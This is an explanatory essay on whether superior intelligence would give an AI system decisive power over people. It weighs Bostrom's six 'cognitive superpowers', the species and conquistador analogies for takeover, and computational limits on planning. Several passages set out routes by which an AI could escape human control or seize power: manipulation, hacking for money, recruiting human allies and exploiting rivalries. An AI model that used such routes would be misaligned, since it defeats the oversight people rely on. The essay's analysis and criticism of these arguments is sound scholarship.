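# Whether Superior Intelligence Gives Decisive Power over the World

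## The claim that intelligence gives decisive power

Many arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe assume that a system much more intelligent than people could take control of events away from them. The best-known statement of this assumption is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). People have disputed it ever since, including some who agree that such a system could be built. Sceptics think the system would not gain much control, because the future is hard to predict, long plans go wrong and people are stubborn.

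Suppose that a company builds a program that outperforms every person at every cognitive task where better performance is possible. The program has little property and no political or military authority, and its owners can cut off its electricity. If its aims conflicted with those of the people around it, and some of them noticed and resisted, would it prevail?

The *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), an introduction for lay readers that draws on Bostrom's book, argues that superior intelligence gives decisive power, starting with a comparison between people and lions. People are weaker and slower than lions but dominate them completely. A single person among a pack of lions, with nothing to build tools from, would still die, but the FAQ replies that a program would never be in that position. It would have human civilization around it, with people to persuade and computers to break into. To show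 how little one needs at the start, the FAQ cites Satoshi Nakamoto, the unidentified designer of Bitcoin, who turned a post on an internet forum into a fortune of billions of dollars. The example is weaker than it looks because it picks one winner from the many clever people who have posted designs on forums, and Nakamoto's coins became valuable only because other people wanted them.

Intelligence here means skill at cognitive tasks such as predicting, planning, inventing and persuading. Power is the ability to change the world as one chooses, even when others resist. The program in the example is highly intelligent on its first day but has almost no power.

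A decisive advantage is a lead in power large enough to prevail over all opponents combined. Bostrom's term is "decisive strategic advantage", by which he meant a position that would allow complete world domination. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that what counts as decisive depends on the circumstances. A technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, since a dominant power may have to be safe from every attack, present and future. So even if the claim about decisive advantage were refuted, AI systems might still do great harm, or even wreck the world.

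Headroom is the distance between the best human performance at a task and the best performance possible. Tic-tac-toe has no headroom because a careful child can play it perfectly, so a more intelligent player can't play it any better.

### Skill and success

People who argue about AI often define intelligence in a way that already includes power. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls being asked what intelligence is and answering that it is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person replied that by that definition, Donald Trump is the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. Patel adds that Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived.

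If intelligence means achieving one's goals, then the claim that a vastly more intelligent system would get its way is true by definition and uninformative about AI. An argument goes wrong when it mixes this meaning with another, cognitive skill. For example, a writer may cite AI systems' rising scores in mathematics and programming, which are evidence of skill, and conclude that the systems will soon get whatever they aim at. That would follow only if the scores measured success in the world. If "intelligence" consistently means cognitive skill, the claim is empirical and may be false.

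Patel thinks the claim is largely false for the skills that AI companies now train. He also considers a narrow definition of intelligence, roughly the ability to manipulate abstract concepts and rotate shapes, and notes that the most powerful people do not have the most of it. He thinks power comes mainly from the authority and trust that get large numbers of people to work with you. On this account, Trump is powerful because the government gives him a lot of authority and hundreds of millions of people see that government as legitimate.

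But intelligence can be defined more broadly than "rotating shapes" and more narrowly than "getting what you want". Choosing allies, bargaining and judging what an audience will accept are cognitive tasks too, and some people do them far better than others. Patel accepts that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. A reader's reply on the Effective Altruism Forum adds that one system might combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's social intuition, and run as thousands of cooperating copies. This is a fair answer to the point about physicists but a weaker one to the point about authority, because a program with a president's political skill still does not hold the office.

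If persuasion counts as a cognitive skill, it has to be measured separately from the persuader's position. People agree to a president's request partly because the president made it, so how often someone gets agreement reflects position as well as skill. Comparing persuaders who have the same position, audience, information and time isolates the difference in skill.

The word "superintelligence" has the same ambiguity. The 2026 forum post *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence* argued that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, does not believe in it, largely because he expects less dramatic effects from very capable AI than the post's author does. One commenter objected that Bostrom defines superintelligence as intellects that greatly outperform the best human minds across many general domains, a definition that does not include vast effects on the world.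 The author replied that he was using the word sloppily for a bundle of beliefs, and offered to use a better name for the idea that vast differences in intelligence produce magical-seeming results very fast.

In an interview quoted by commenters, Amodei said that intelligence has diminishing returns. He said that chess and Go have an extremely high ceiling, but that in biology you eventually have to try things and then get the medicine past regulators. He also said that an AI that did not have to care about people might go off to Mars and build its own society there. So at least some of the limits he describes apply mainly to an AI that works within society and follows its rules.

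### People with tools

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor break intelligence down into capability and power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They argue that people owe their power to technology, because modern humans differ little biologically from their distant ancestors and yet can change the planet's climate.

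The fear about AI is then that rising capability gives AI systems power, and that this power leads to a loss of human control. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, those who worry about superintelligence have little hope of stopping capable systems from gaining power, so they work on making powerful systems act in line with human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities are likely to rise indefinitely, but want to keep capable systems from gaining power. They propose audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and the old security rule that a user or program gets only the access its task requires.

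This correction is useful, but Narayanan and Kapoor also make a stronger claim, that there is no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI. This treats a person plus AI as a single unit, so every gain in AI counts as a gain for the person, and the claim remains true however good the AI becomes and however little the person adds. In chess, for example, Narayanan and Kapoor grant that a person who teams up with a program can hardly do better than defer to it. The team is then as strong as the program, and the person contributes only the decision to play. Deferring is safe enough with a chess program, which has no aims beyond the board. The dispute is about whether it would be safe with a system that has wider aims, and a choice of unit cannot settle that. Choosing this unit comes close to making the claim that intelligence gives decisive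 power false by definition, which is the opposite of the problem with Patel's first definition.

Their essay also contains an argument that does not depend on the unit. They attribute the machine's dominance in chess to speed, which they think matters in few real tasks. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, they argue that narrow automatic tools can do the fast part while people stay in charge of the whole. They expect AI to far outperform people at relatively few real-world tasks, and not at forecasting or persuasion. Evidence can settle these claims about how far AI can surpass people.

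### The argument in premises

With skill and power kept apart, the argument for decisive advantage has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI system far exceeds people in cognitive skill.
2. The tasks that decide conflicts leave much room above human performance (the headroom premise).
3. Better performance at those tasks outweighs the resources, numbers and established position of people (the conversion premise).
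4. No opponent, including people aided by other AI systems, gains comparable abilities in time (the rivals premise).
5. Therefore the system can gain a decisive advantage.

The argument concerns only ability. The wider case for existential risk ("x-risk") from AI also needs claims about what AI systems would aim at. Grace (2022) set out that case in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* to look for weaknesses in it. Either the argument about ability or the claims about aims could fail without the other failing.

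Sceptics about power can grant premise 1, but much depends on what "far" means. According to Grace, AI systems that in total are slightly more capable than the mathematician John von Neumann probably cannot take over the world, while systems as capable as a million present-day human civilizations probably can. On the most generous reading, the system is as far above people as each task permits. How far that is depends on the headroom premise.

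Grace's examples show that headroom varies greatly between tasks. Some tasks are too simple to leave any. Others, such as designing forks, leave little because people already get most of the possible value. Still others are so complex that further improvement soon becomes intractable, and she doubts that AI could forecast the weather much further ahead than people do. Headroom is likely to be large where thinking time is the bottleneck, where people use clumsy methods, as they did in arithmetic before calculators, and in contests, where it is enough to be better than the opponent. She guesses that there is a lot of headroom overall, but does not find this obvious. Contests matter most for the question of power, because the winner's share of a zero-sum contest may be all that a system needs, even though a human winner would get just as much.

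The comparison with lions tends to hide the conversion premise. Grace writes that intelligence helps in gaining power, but so do money, social standing, allies and a reputation for being trustworthy, which AI systems may well lack. She knows of no reason to think that a difference in intelligence must eventually outweigh differences in everything else. Suppose Charlotte is more intelligent than David, but David starts with more control. One theory is that control leads to more control, so David will have a still larger share later. Another is that Charlotte's intelligence will eventually give her the larger share despite David's head start. The argument for decisive advantage needs the second theory. The first, which people often cite to explain why an AI would become unstoppable, favours humanity for as long as humanity is ahead. In a review of Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Ernest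 Davis made a related criticism of the assumption that a large gain in intelligence brings a correspondingly large gain in power.

Narayanan and Kapoor's valid point about people with tools bears on the rivals premise. As Grace points out, "human level" changes as people's tools improve. An AI system that makes pictures may be much faster than an artist of 2015 but hardly faster than an artist of late 2022 who uses AI tools. She sees some advantages for an AI system that pursues a goal by itself: there may be no equivalent tool for people to use, the system can fit every step of a task to the final goal, and it loses no time passing work between a person and a tool. That lost time matters mostly in brief, rapid tasks, and much less in a single large decision, where using a calculator is worth the delay. A commenter on her essay expects two AI systems working together to beat a person working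 with one. That may be right, but it does not establish the rivals premise, because the people on the other side can also have many AI systems, provided that those systems work for them.

The premises also have to be true of the same tasks. Suppose there is much room to surpass humans at proving theorems, and that better generalship makes victory in war much more likely. Together, these facts would support the claim only if proving theorems helped win wars, or if there were also much room to surpass humans at generalship.

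### Bostrom's six skills

Which tasks decide conflicts? Bostrom's answer is a list of six "cognitive superpowers". The notes for an online reading group on his book, *Superintelligence 8*, summarize what each would be for:

- intelligence amplification, by which a system improves its own intelligence
- strategizing, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition
- social manipulation, for winning support and escaping human control
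- hacking, for stealing money and hardware, and again for escape
- technology research, for making weapons and means of surveillance
- economic productivity, for earning the money to pay for the rest

Bostrom calls such a skill a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization. Anyone who credits a system with a superpower in hacking has therefore already granted that there is room to exceed human performance at hacking and that no rival has caught up. The only remaining question is whether the system can convert that skill into power.

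A system need not begin with all six superpowers. The reading group's summary gives the example of a system with strong AI research skills, which might use them to build the social skills it lacked. The discussion under the notes includes other examples. A system with superpower-level social manipulation could recruit human AI researchers to help. A system with ordinary human charm could also recruit them if it had a lot of money, which it could get through hacking, economic productivity, or selling products developed through technology research.

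A limit on one skill need not defeat the conclusion, because the argument requires only one route to power that stays open from beginning to end. Even if somebody proved that no speaker, however brilliant, can talk people into acting against their interests, a system could still pay them or offer them something that serves both their interests and its own. To block the argument, a critic needs either a separate obstacle on each route or a limit on something that all the routes depend on. Prediction is a promising candidate for such a limit, since investors, strategists and manipulators all have to guess what other people will do.

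Using one skill to make up for the lack of another is also difficult, because it usually requires going through institutions that people run. One participant in the reading group imagined a trading program that gained a significant proportion of the world's wealth, giving great power to whoever controlled it. Another answered that the world would permanently shut the stock markets rather than let a single actor become so dominant, and that anyone who wanted shares afterwards would have to appear in person and sign on paper. Governments might not act in time. But money in a bank account gives power only while the bank honours the balance, so a system that uses money to make up for a lack of authority depends on the people whose resistance it has to overcome.

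## Evidence from species, leaders and societies

Intelligence differs greatly between species and less between people, and these differences give some evidence of how much power it brings. Writers on AI risk often cite lions, and also chimpanzees, which survive only in forests that people control. If people owe this control to their intelligence, an AI system more intelligent than people by a similar margin might have the same control over them. The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* gives the example of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who used the analogy to answer several objections from the AI researcher François Chollet.

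### The argument from species

Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made this case in his 2007 essay *The Power of Intelligence*. He asks what an observer would have made of human ancestors five million years ago. Other animals had claws, shells and venom, and had long fought without any species winning outright. The human line had weak fingers. Told that these creatures would one day work steel, the observer would have objected that there was no steel lying around and that no animal's body gets hot enough to melt metal. The observer would have been wrong because each tool made the next one possible, and nobody could have guessed the whole sequence from the start. Yudkowsky thinks people make the same mistake when they call an AI harmless because it has an internet connection but no robot body.

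He also objects to contrasting intelligence with other sources of power. He answers the claim that intelligence is no match for a gun by pointing out that intelligence produced guns, as it did money, and he places charisma in the brain too. The point about guns is weaker than the one about charisma, because in a fight it matters who has the gun now. Having minds that can invent guns does not help the unarmed side until it has had time to make something better, though early humans had a great deal of time.

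Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, returned to the subject in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose first chapter is titled "Humanity's Special Power". In the book's online supplement, under the heading *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, they define intelligence by two kinds of work it does, prediction and steering. Prediction is anticipating what one will observe, and anyone can score it against what then happens. Steering is finding actions that lead to a chosen outcome. The chess program Stockfish steers extremely well on a chessboard, because it checkmates human opponents almost whatever they try.

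In chess, steering can make up for some lack of resources. In *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, also from the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the former world chess champion Magnus Carlsen could start without a rook and still beat most players. The wider the gap in skill, the more pieces he could give away. This illustrates the conversion premise well, because it treats skill and material as trading off at some rate. But the trade has a limit, since even a perfect player cannot checkmate with a lone king. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention in passing that a human opponent could turn off the chess engine Stockfish. That is not a legal move in chess, but the owners of a dangerous AI system would be free to try it.

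Their idea of relative efficiency is more convincing. Alice is efficient relative to Bob if Bob cannot predict any of her mistakes, even though she makes some. Stock prices are like this for most investors. Today's price may well be wrong, but hardly anyone can tell whether it is too high or too low. So a reader who spots a flaw in an imagined superintelligence's plan should assume that the superintelligence would spot it too. This answers many quick objections, but it does not show that a better plan exists, since a player who makes no mistakes can still lose from a bad enough position.

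### Brains and accumulated knowledge

Brains alone do not explain the history of human power. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman point out that the Scientific Revolution led to a trillion-fold increase in the distances people can measure, even though their brains were much the same as those of their hunter-gatherer ancestors. They attribute the difference between Newton and Archimedes to Newton's later birth, which gave him more earlier work to build on.

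Grace makes the same objection with two imaginary people. Alice is a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob is an average person in 21st-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Most of what Bob enjoys comes from the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them, not from his own. Bob also benefits from banks, instant messages and other means of coordinating with strangers. Grace concludes that a machine with one person's intelligence and nothing else would probably do about as well as Alice.

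A comparison with chimpanzees shows the importance of accumulated knowledge. In *How Culture Makes Us Smarter*, Stewart-Williams notes that the high point of chimpanzee culture is still what it was ten thousand years ago, using twigs to fish termites out of their mounds. Humans were already more powerful than chimpanzees before farming or writing. With stone tools and fire, they had settled every continent except Antarctica, while chimpanzees stayed in Africa. But most of the growth in human power came later, from knowledge that people passed on.

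Supporters of the species argument can reply that the capacity to accumulate culture is itself cognitive, since a chimpanzee raised in a human household does not learn engineering. Joseph Henrich, who studies human evolution at Harvard, partly supports this reply. He told Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) that human cultural capacities are a specialized product of natural selection and not simply a by-product of intelligence. On his account, genes and culture have shaped each other for more than a million years, producing, among other things, a long childhood in which the brain stays easy to rewire. So brains did change in a way that mattered, but the change made people better at learning from each other, and not necessarily much better at working things out alone.

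In an experiment published in 2007, Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tasks to two-and-a-half-year-old children, chimpanzees and orangutans. According to the summary in *Cultural Intelligence Hypothesis*, the children did about as well as chimpanzees on tasks about the physical world and much better on social ones. On tasks that required understanding what someone else had in mind, the children scored 0.65, chimpanzees 0.40 and orangutans 0.36. Chimpanzees beat the children at three tasks, including one with a tool, where they scored 0.74 to the children's 0.23. The result suggests that social skills develop first and help children learn other skills. It does not show that adult humans reason about physical things no better than apes, because toddlers are far from adult ability.

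Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, uses the cultural account to argue that no future system could be to people what people are to chimpanzees. People went from having no symbolic language to having one, and from no cumulative technology to a great deal. He says these "zero-to-one" steps can happen only once. Someone who already has a theory that predicts planetary motion can refine it, but cannot go from no physics to physics again. People could therefore understand a superintelligence in general terms, using physics, economics and game theory, whereas chimpanzees have no concepts for human politics.

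This is a reasonable argument about understanding, but understanding gives little protection in a conflict. Someone who knows the rules of chess, and exactly how a chess program searches for moves, still loses to it. Vinding's claim that no comparable step remains is also hard to check, because before language existed, nobody could have listed it among the abilities they lacked.

Grace also applies the cultural account to AI, with a best guess that AI systems would be better than people at extracting information from humanity's stock of knowledge and at coordinating. An AI system that learns from human writing begins with thousands of years of accumulated work, and one copy can pass what it learns to others. Some knowledge is harder to get. People pick up habits by living among others, and a factory embodies its designers' work, which even its owner may never have seen written down. Grace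 thinks AI systems could probably learn from these sources too, if people gave them the same opportunities.

But inheriting human knowledge only brings an AI system level with people, who already have it. To get ahead, the system has to add something, and Grace argues that one mind adds very little compared with a society. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann's help. A system twice as intelligent as any human would have a larger share of the technology that everyone can buy, not technology twice as good. If its owners sell its work, they are paid for it, but their customers get the benefits. Grace allows for an exception where achievement depends on the best individual rather than on numbers. A mathematics problem that is too hard for every human mathematician may be too hard for all of them together, in which case the first system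 to solve it has surpassed the whole profession.

The cultural objection refutes the species argument when it claims that one clever mind could overpower a civilization because one clever ape overpowered the others. It doesn't rule out a version about groups, in which a large population of AI systems builds up knowledge faster than people do and doesn't share it. Whether that could happen depends on how many systems there are, how fast they work and how much people let them do.

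### Intelligence and rank among people

Grace doubts that the most intelligent people tend to be in charge, as they should if intelligence readily turned into power. She cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130, two standard deviations above average, earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected representatives score only somewhat above the public, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. She observes that people often get rich and famous by displaying cognitive skill, as writers and comedians do, and less often by using it to make decisions, as engineers do. She admits that this may only reflect which professions give most of the rewards to a few stars.

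Barak and Edelman give more exact figures from a study, by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues, of Swedish men who had taken the army's entrance tests. Scores on the cognitive test average 5 points, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread) of 2. A man who scores 7 is therefore one standard deviation above average, equivalent to an IQ of 115.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above average | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
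|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |

If the scores follow a bell curve, the average head of a large firm outscores about 80 percent of men and the average doctor about 88 percent. But the executive earns three times as much as the doctor and directs far more people. Barak and Edelman take this to suggest that greater cognitive skill helps less in leadership than in professional work, which fits their wider argument about long-term planning.

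The figures support them less than they first appear to. Among chief executives, both scores and earnings rise with the size of the firm, as one would expect if intelligence helped people reach positions of greater power. This is not proof, since large firms may just prefer candidates with good degrees. The gap between doctors and the heads of large firms is also only about a third of a standard deviation, or five IQ points, which is too small to settle what would happen with a system far more intelligent than any human.

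Statistics also help explain why leaders need not have extreme scores. Medical schools select largely on academic results, which resemble the test, while boards and voters look at many other things, such as ambition, stamina, charm and connections. Suppose that nine unrelated traits, including intelligence, matter equally for becoming a chief executive, and that those who succeed are three standard deviations above average on the nine combined. They would on average be only one standard deviation above the mean on each trait, so their intelligence would look unremarkable even though it mattered as much as any other trait. An AI system would not require the same compromise, since a developer could in principle raise its performance on several of those traits at once, though its connections would still depend on other people.

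Grace argues that the range of human performance is often wide, and so rejects the objection that people are too alike for comparisons among them to show what a large difference in intelligence would do. Vinding supports this with Elo chess ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. A beginner has about 300 points and a novice about 800, while Carlsen's peak was 2,882. Computers could beat novices in the 1950s but did not beat the world champion until 1997, after the available computing power had grown a million-fold. Vinding cites estimates that perfect play would be rated around 3,600, about 700 points above Carlsen's peak, which would put most of the distance from a beginner to perfect play within the human range.

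A lead of 700 rating points is small compared with the human range, but the weaker player can expect to score less than 2 percent of the available points, so the better player wins nearly every game. The width of the human range is therefore weak evidence about whether a system beyond it would win a contest.

People may also differ from one another in intelligence for different reasons than they would differ from a better-designed mind. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) discusses one possible explanation, that much human variation comes from harmful mutations. Breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, but the amount of damage doesn't show how hard it would be to improve the design. The post questions whether this is the whole explanation, because the gap between a mouse and an ordinary person still looks far larger than the gap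 between an ordinary person and Einstein.

Grace raises a similar difficulty by comparing elephants with gnats. Elephants are far more intelligent than gnats but do not rule them, and have no obviously greater control over the environment. This is good evidence that a lead in intelligence does not always bring control, but there could still be a threshold above which a species can accumulate technology and below which extra intelligence adds little control. Even when a species is above that threshold, the size of its lead over another species is a poor guide to how well it can control that species. Rats are less intelligent than chimpanzees, and people have tried much harder to get rid of them, but rats thrive in large cities while chimpanzees are endangered. Numbers, fast breeding and the ability to hide have protected rats better than intelligence has protected chimpanzees.

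### Individuals and nations

Patel cites the economist Garett Jones, who has argued that IQ is only modestly correlated with income among individuals, but that a country's average IQ is strongly correlated with how well the country does. Jones explains the difference by arguing that the benefits of intelligence spill over to other people. In his account, populations with higher scores save and cooperate more, and can organize projects too complex for any individual. Patel gives the example of Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty, while Britain, which had many people like him, built an empire.

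The national figures are much less reliable than the Swedish ones. Critics of the best-known collections of national IQ scores object that many of the samples are small, old or unrepresentative, especially in poorer countries. It is also unclear how far higher scores make countries richer and how far wealth raises scores. Rich countries have better schooling, nutrition and health, all of which raise test scores. In many countries average scores rose by about three points a decade during much of the 20th century, far too fast for genetic change to explain, so a country's score is partly a result of its development. Scores and wealth would be strongly correlated even if wealth were the main cause. Countries also differ in their institutions, trade and history, and with fewer than two hundred countries to compare, it is hard to separate the effects of these from the effect of average scores.

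Jones's point about spillovers does not rest only on the national scores, since Trevithick's story and Grace's Alice and Bob also illustrate it. It suggests looking at populations of AI systems, as the cultural account did. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete others in ordinary capitalist ways, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone. In that case, the spillovers would at first make people richer, as Trevithick's engines did. They would give AI systems a decisive advantage only if the systems came to cooperate mainly with each other and could keep the gains from everyone else.

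### Small forces that conquered large states

In the early 16th century, a few hundred Europeans brought down empires of millions. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, used these conquests in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, to argue that an AI system with few resources would not need godlike technology to overcome the rest of the world.

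Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He took the Aztec emperor hostage in his capital, Tenochtitlán, a city of more than 200,000 people. In 1520 the inhabitants rose up and drove the Spaniards out, killing many of them. Cortés took shelter with the Tlaxcalans, a people hostile to the Aztecs, and returned the next year with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. Francisco Pizarro had 168 soldiers when he entered Inca territory in 1532. He invited the emperor to a meeting, ambushed him and ruled for a time through captives and puppet rulers. Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who usually had about a thousand European soldiers, seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513.

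The first commenter on the essay argued that Old World diseases were the main cause of the American conquests, citing historians and estimates that the diseases killed 90 to 95 percent of the native population. Smallpox reached the Incas before Pizarro and killed the emperor and his successor. The civil war that followed was barely over when Pizarro arrived. In Mexico, smallpox wrecked the Aztec chain of command. The commenter added that Africans had immunity to the same diseases, and that this was why Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa until the late 19th century, although many African states had no better technology than the Aztecs.

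Kokotajlo at first conceded that such conquests might need a time of chaos, but he withdrew the concession after reading three long histories. He has a point about Mexico, where smallpox also killed Cortés's allies, and Afonso succeeded without any plague. But Afonso had more support from home than the other two, and he was only trying to hold ports, whereas they conquered empires during epidemics.

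Technology helped the invaders but did not make them invincible. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo said that the Spaniards' guns took two minutes to reload and they fought mostly with swords. Many of them swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. Some of Afonso's enemies had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have taken Mexico.

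Local allies mattered more than the equipment. They made up nearly 99 percent of the army that took Tenochtitlán, by the lowest estimate. Kokotajlo describes conquest as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings new allies for the next battle, so a conqueror never has to face all opponents at once. A commenter on his talk stressed that the allies had aims of their own. Mexico contained many mutually hostile peoples, who looked for partners against the strongest local power and found one in Cortés. For years afterwards the Spaniards governed through local elites and existing tribute systems, and establishing direct control took far longer than the conquest.

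Kokotajlo calls the remaining ingredient cunning, meaning skill in strategy and diplomacy. The conquistadors judged well whom to threaten and when they could break their word. Much of the evidence for this comes from the conquistadors themselves, so it needs care. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, warns that the Spaniards' letters and memoirs presented their exploitation as a just war and belittled the people they had conquered. A successful gamble can also look like good judgment. When asked about failed expeditions, Kokotajlo said that perhaps six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar, and that Cortés and Pizarro had nearly met the same end.

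Even if the cunning was real, Kokotajlo does not attribute it to greater intelligence. He thinks the Spaniards and Portuguese had experience of invading unfamiliar societies, while the people they attacked had no experience of such invasions. He suggests that intelligence might help an AI system as much as experience helped them. That is possible, but the conquests cannot confirm it, because the two sides differed in experience rather than intelligence. The conquests do count against one objection to the conversion premise, because they show that a force can start with a tiny share of the world's resources and still win, provided that enough people on the other side find it useful to join.

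The conquests also weaken the case for relying on rivalry among AI systems for protection. Pizarro's men later fought a civil war among themselves in Peru and still kept control of the country. While Cortés was holding the Aztec emperor captive, a second Spanish force twice the size of his own landed to arrest him. This conflict might have saved the Aztecs, but Cortés defeated the second force in a surprise attack, and the survivors joined his army.

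## Combinatorial explosion and the returns to more computation

Investors, strategists and manipulators all have to look ahead, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of steps. A planner with b options at each step has b^d possible plans of d steps. With 10 options per step, there are 10^20 plans of 20 steps, and a computer that checked a billion plans per second would need about 3,000 years to check them all.

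Computer scientists call this growth the combinatorial explosion. It also determines how much extra computation buys. A planner who can evaluate N sequences can cover every possibility to a depth of

d = log N / log b

steps. Multiplying N by a thousand adds the same number of steps whether the planner started with a laptop or a data centre.

In chess, a player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. A thousand times more computation therefore lets an exhaustive search look log 1000 / log 35, or about 1.9, half-moves further ahead, where a half-move is one move by one player. That is slightly less than one extra turn for each side. Doubling the computation adds only a fifth of a half-move.

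Chess programs do better than this because they don't examine every position. Once a program has found one reply that refutes a move, it can reject the move without looking at the other replies. This is called alpha-beta pruning. If a program always examined the best moves first, pruning would reduce the number of positions from b^d to about b^(d/2), and a thousandfold increase in computation would add about 3.9 half-moves. Real programs fall somewhat short of this because they can only guess which moves are best.

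Good judgment about which moves deserve attention can help far more than pruning. With a million evaluations, a program that searches all 35 moves at each turn reaches a depth of 3.9 half-moves, while one that searches only the three most promising reaches 12.6, though it will sometimes miss the right move. Searching all 35 to that depth would take about 10^19 evaluations. Skill and computing power are not interchangeable in the formula, because better judgment lowers b, while faster hardware raises N, which has little effect on depth.

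### An experiment with Stockfish

In *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), a paper for a Florida AI conference, Curry Guinn argues that diminishing returns would leave even an enormously powerful machine only modestly better than people at predicting and planning. The argument consists of a calculation about chaos, which concerns measurement errors, and an experiment on combinatorial explosion in chess.

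Guinn had Stockfish play 100 games against itself and stopped each one after 20 moves. Stockfish then chose a move repeatedly in each resulting position, and the limit on how many positions it could examine doubled from one level to the next. For comparison, Guinn let it examine 2^34 positions (about 17 billion), which took around four hours, and treated the three best moves from that search as correct.

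More search helped a great deal at first and then much less. Beyond about 2^19 positions, or half a million, each doubling of the search changed Stockfish's choice of move in only about 5 percent of cases. A search of 2^30 positions was no more likely to find a right answer than a search of 2^23, although it was 128 times as large.

The comparison with the right answers is better evidence of diminishing returns than the 5 percent figure, because when Stockfish changed its move, it may have been switching between moves of about equal value. But the right answers also came from Stockfish, so the experiment could not reveal mistakes that it makes at every level of search. Guinn mentions that AlphaZero, a neural-network program from the AI company DeepMind, decisively beat Stockfish in a 1,000-game match. AlphaZero examined roughly a thousandth as many positions per second. That version of Stockfish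 evidently left plenty of room for improvement, and AlphaZero improved on it by judging positions better. Guinn replies that neural networks reach limits too, since any given network eventually stops improving with more training. That is true of a given network, but people can replace it with a better one.

The headroom premise depends on how Stockfish compares with people, which Guinn did not examine. At the speed of the four-hour search, Stockfish searches half a million positions in less than half a second. Strong programs that move about that fast already beat the best human players at ordinary chess. The returns to search diminish, but in chess they flatten out well above human level.

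Guinn accepts that a small gain per move can also decide games. Guinn estimates that a player who finds a better move 5 percent of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60 to 70 percent of games, even though this averages only two better moves in a 40-move game. The advantage grows over a series of games. Ignoring draws, a player who wins 60 percent of single games has a 68 percent chance of winning a five-game match and about a 98 percent chance of winning a 101-game match.

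A small advantage in each decision can add up to a large one, depending on the contest. A trader makes thousands of bets and can still profit after losing many of them. A program that tries to escape its owners' control may not get a second attempt, and a player who wins 60 percent of games has only an 8 percent chance of winning five in a row.

Another reason Guinn doubts that machines would easily outdo people is that people could build machines without aims of their own and use them as tools against the dangerous ones. This is an objection to the rivals premise, and it would be just as strong if the chess results had been different.

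### What hardness proofs rule out

Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. A standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. For 20 cities there are about 6 × 10^16 possible round trips. The problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. A method is fast in this sense if its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square or the cube. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for NP-hard problems, but nobody has proved it.

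If they are right, even a superintelligence could not write a fast program that finds the exact answer in every case. But the forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* explains that a particular case may have some regularity that makes it easy, an approximate answer may be good enough, and a planner can sometimes avoid the problem altogether.

Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* develops this into a reply to critics such as the technologist Ramez Naam. In Gwern's reconstruction, these critics argue that most tasks an intelligent agent faces are hard in the technical sense, so the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its competitors. They add that solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly larger rewards, which make little difference in the long run. Gwern considers every step of this argument doubtful or false.

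The evidence against the first link is strong. Programs have found the exact shortest route for travelling salesman problems of up to 85,900 cities. By 2007, they had also found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.05 percent of the shortest possible length. Logistics companies routinely solve such problems because ordinary delivery routes are much easier than the worst cases a mathematician can construct.

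Approximation doesn't always help, though. The 3-SAT problem is to make a series of yes-or-no choices that satisfy a long list of conditions. Each condition mentions three of the choices and holds if at least one of them goes the specified way. Choosing at random satisfies seven-eighths of the conditions on average. Unless fast methods exist for all NP-hard problems, no fast method can guarantee to do better than that in every case, even when all the conditions can be satisfied. Programs still solve many practical 3-SAT problems completely, including some with millions of conditions.

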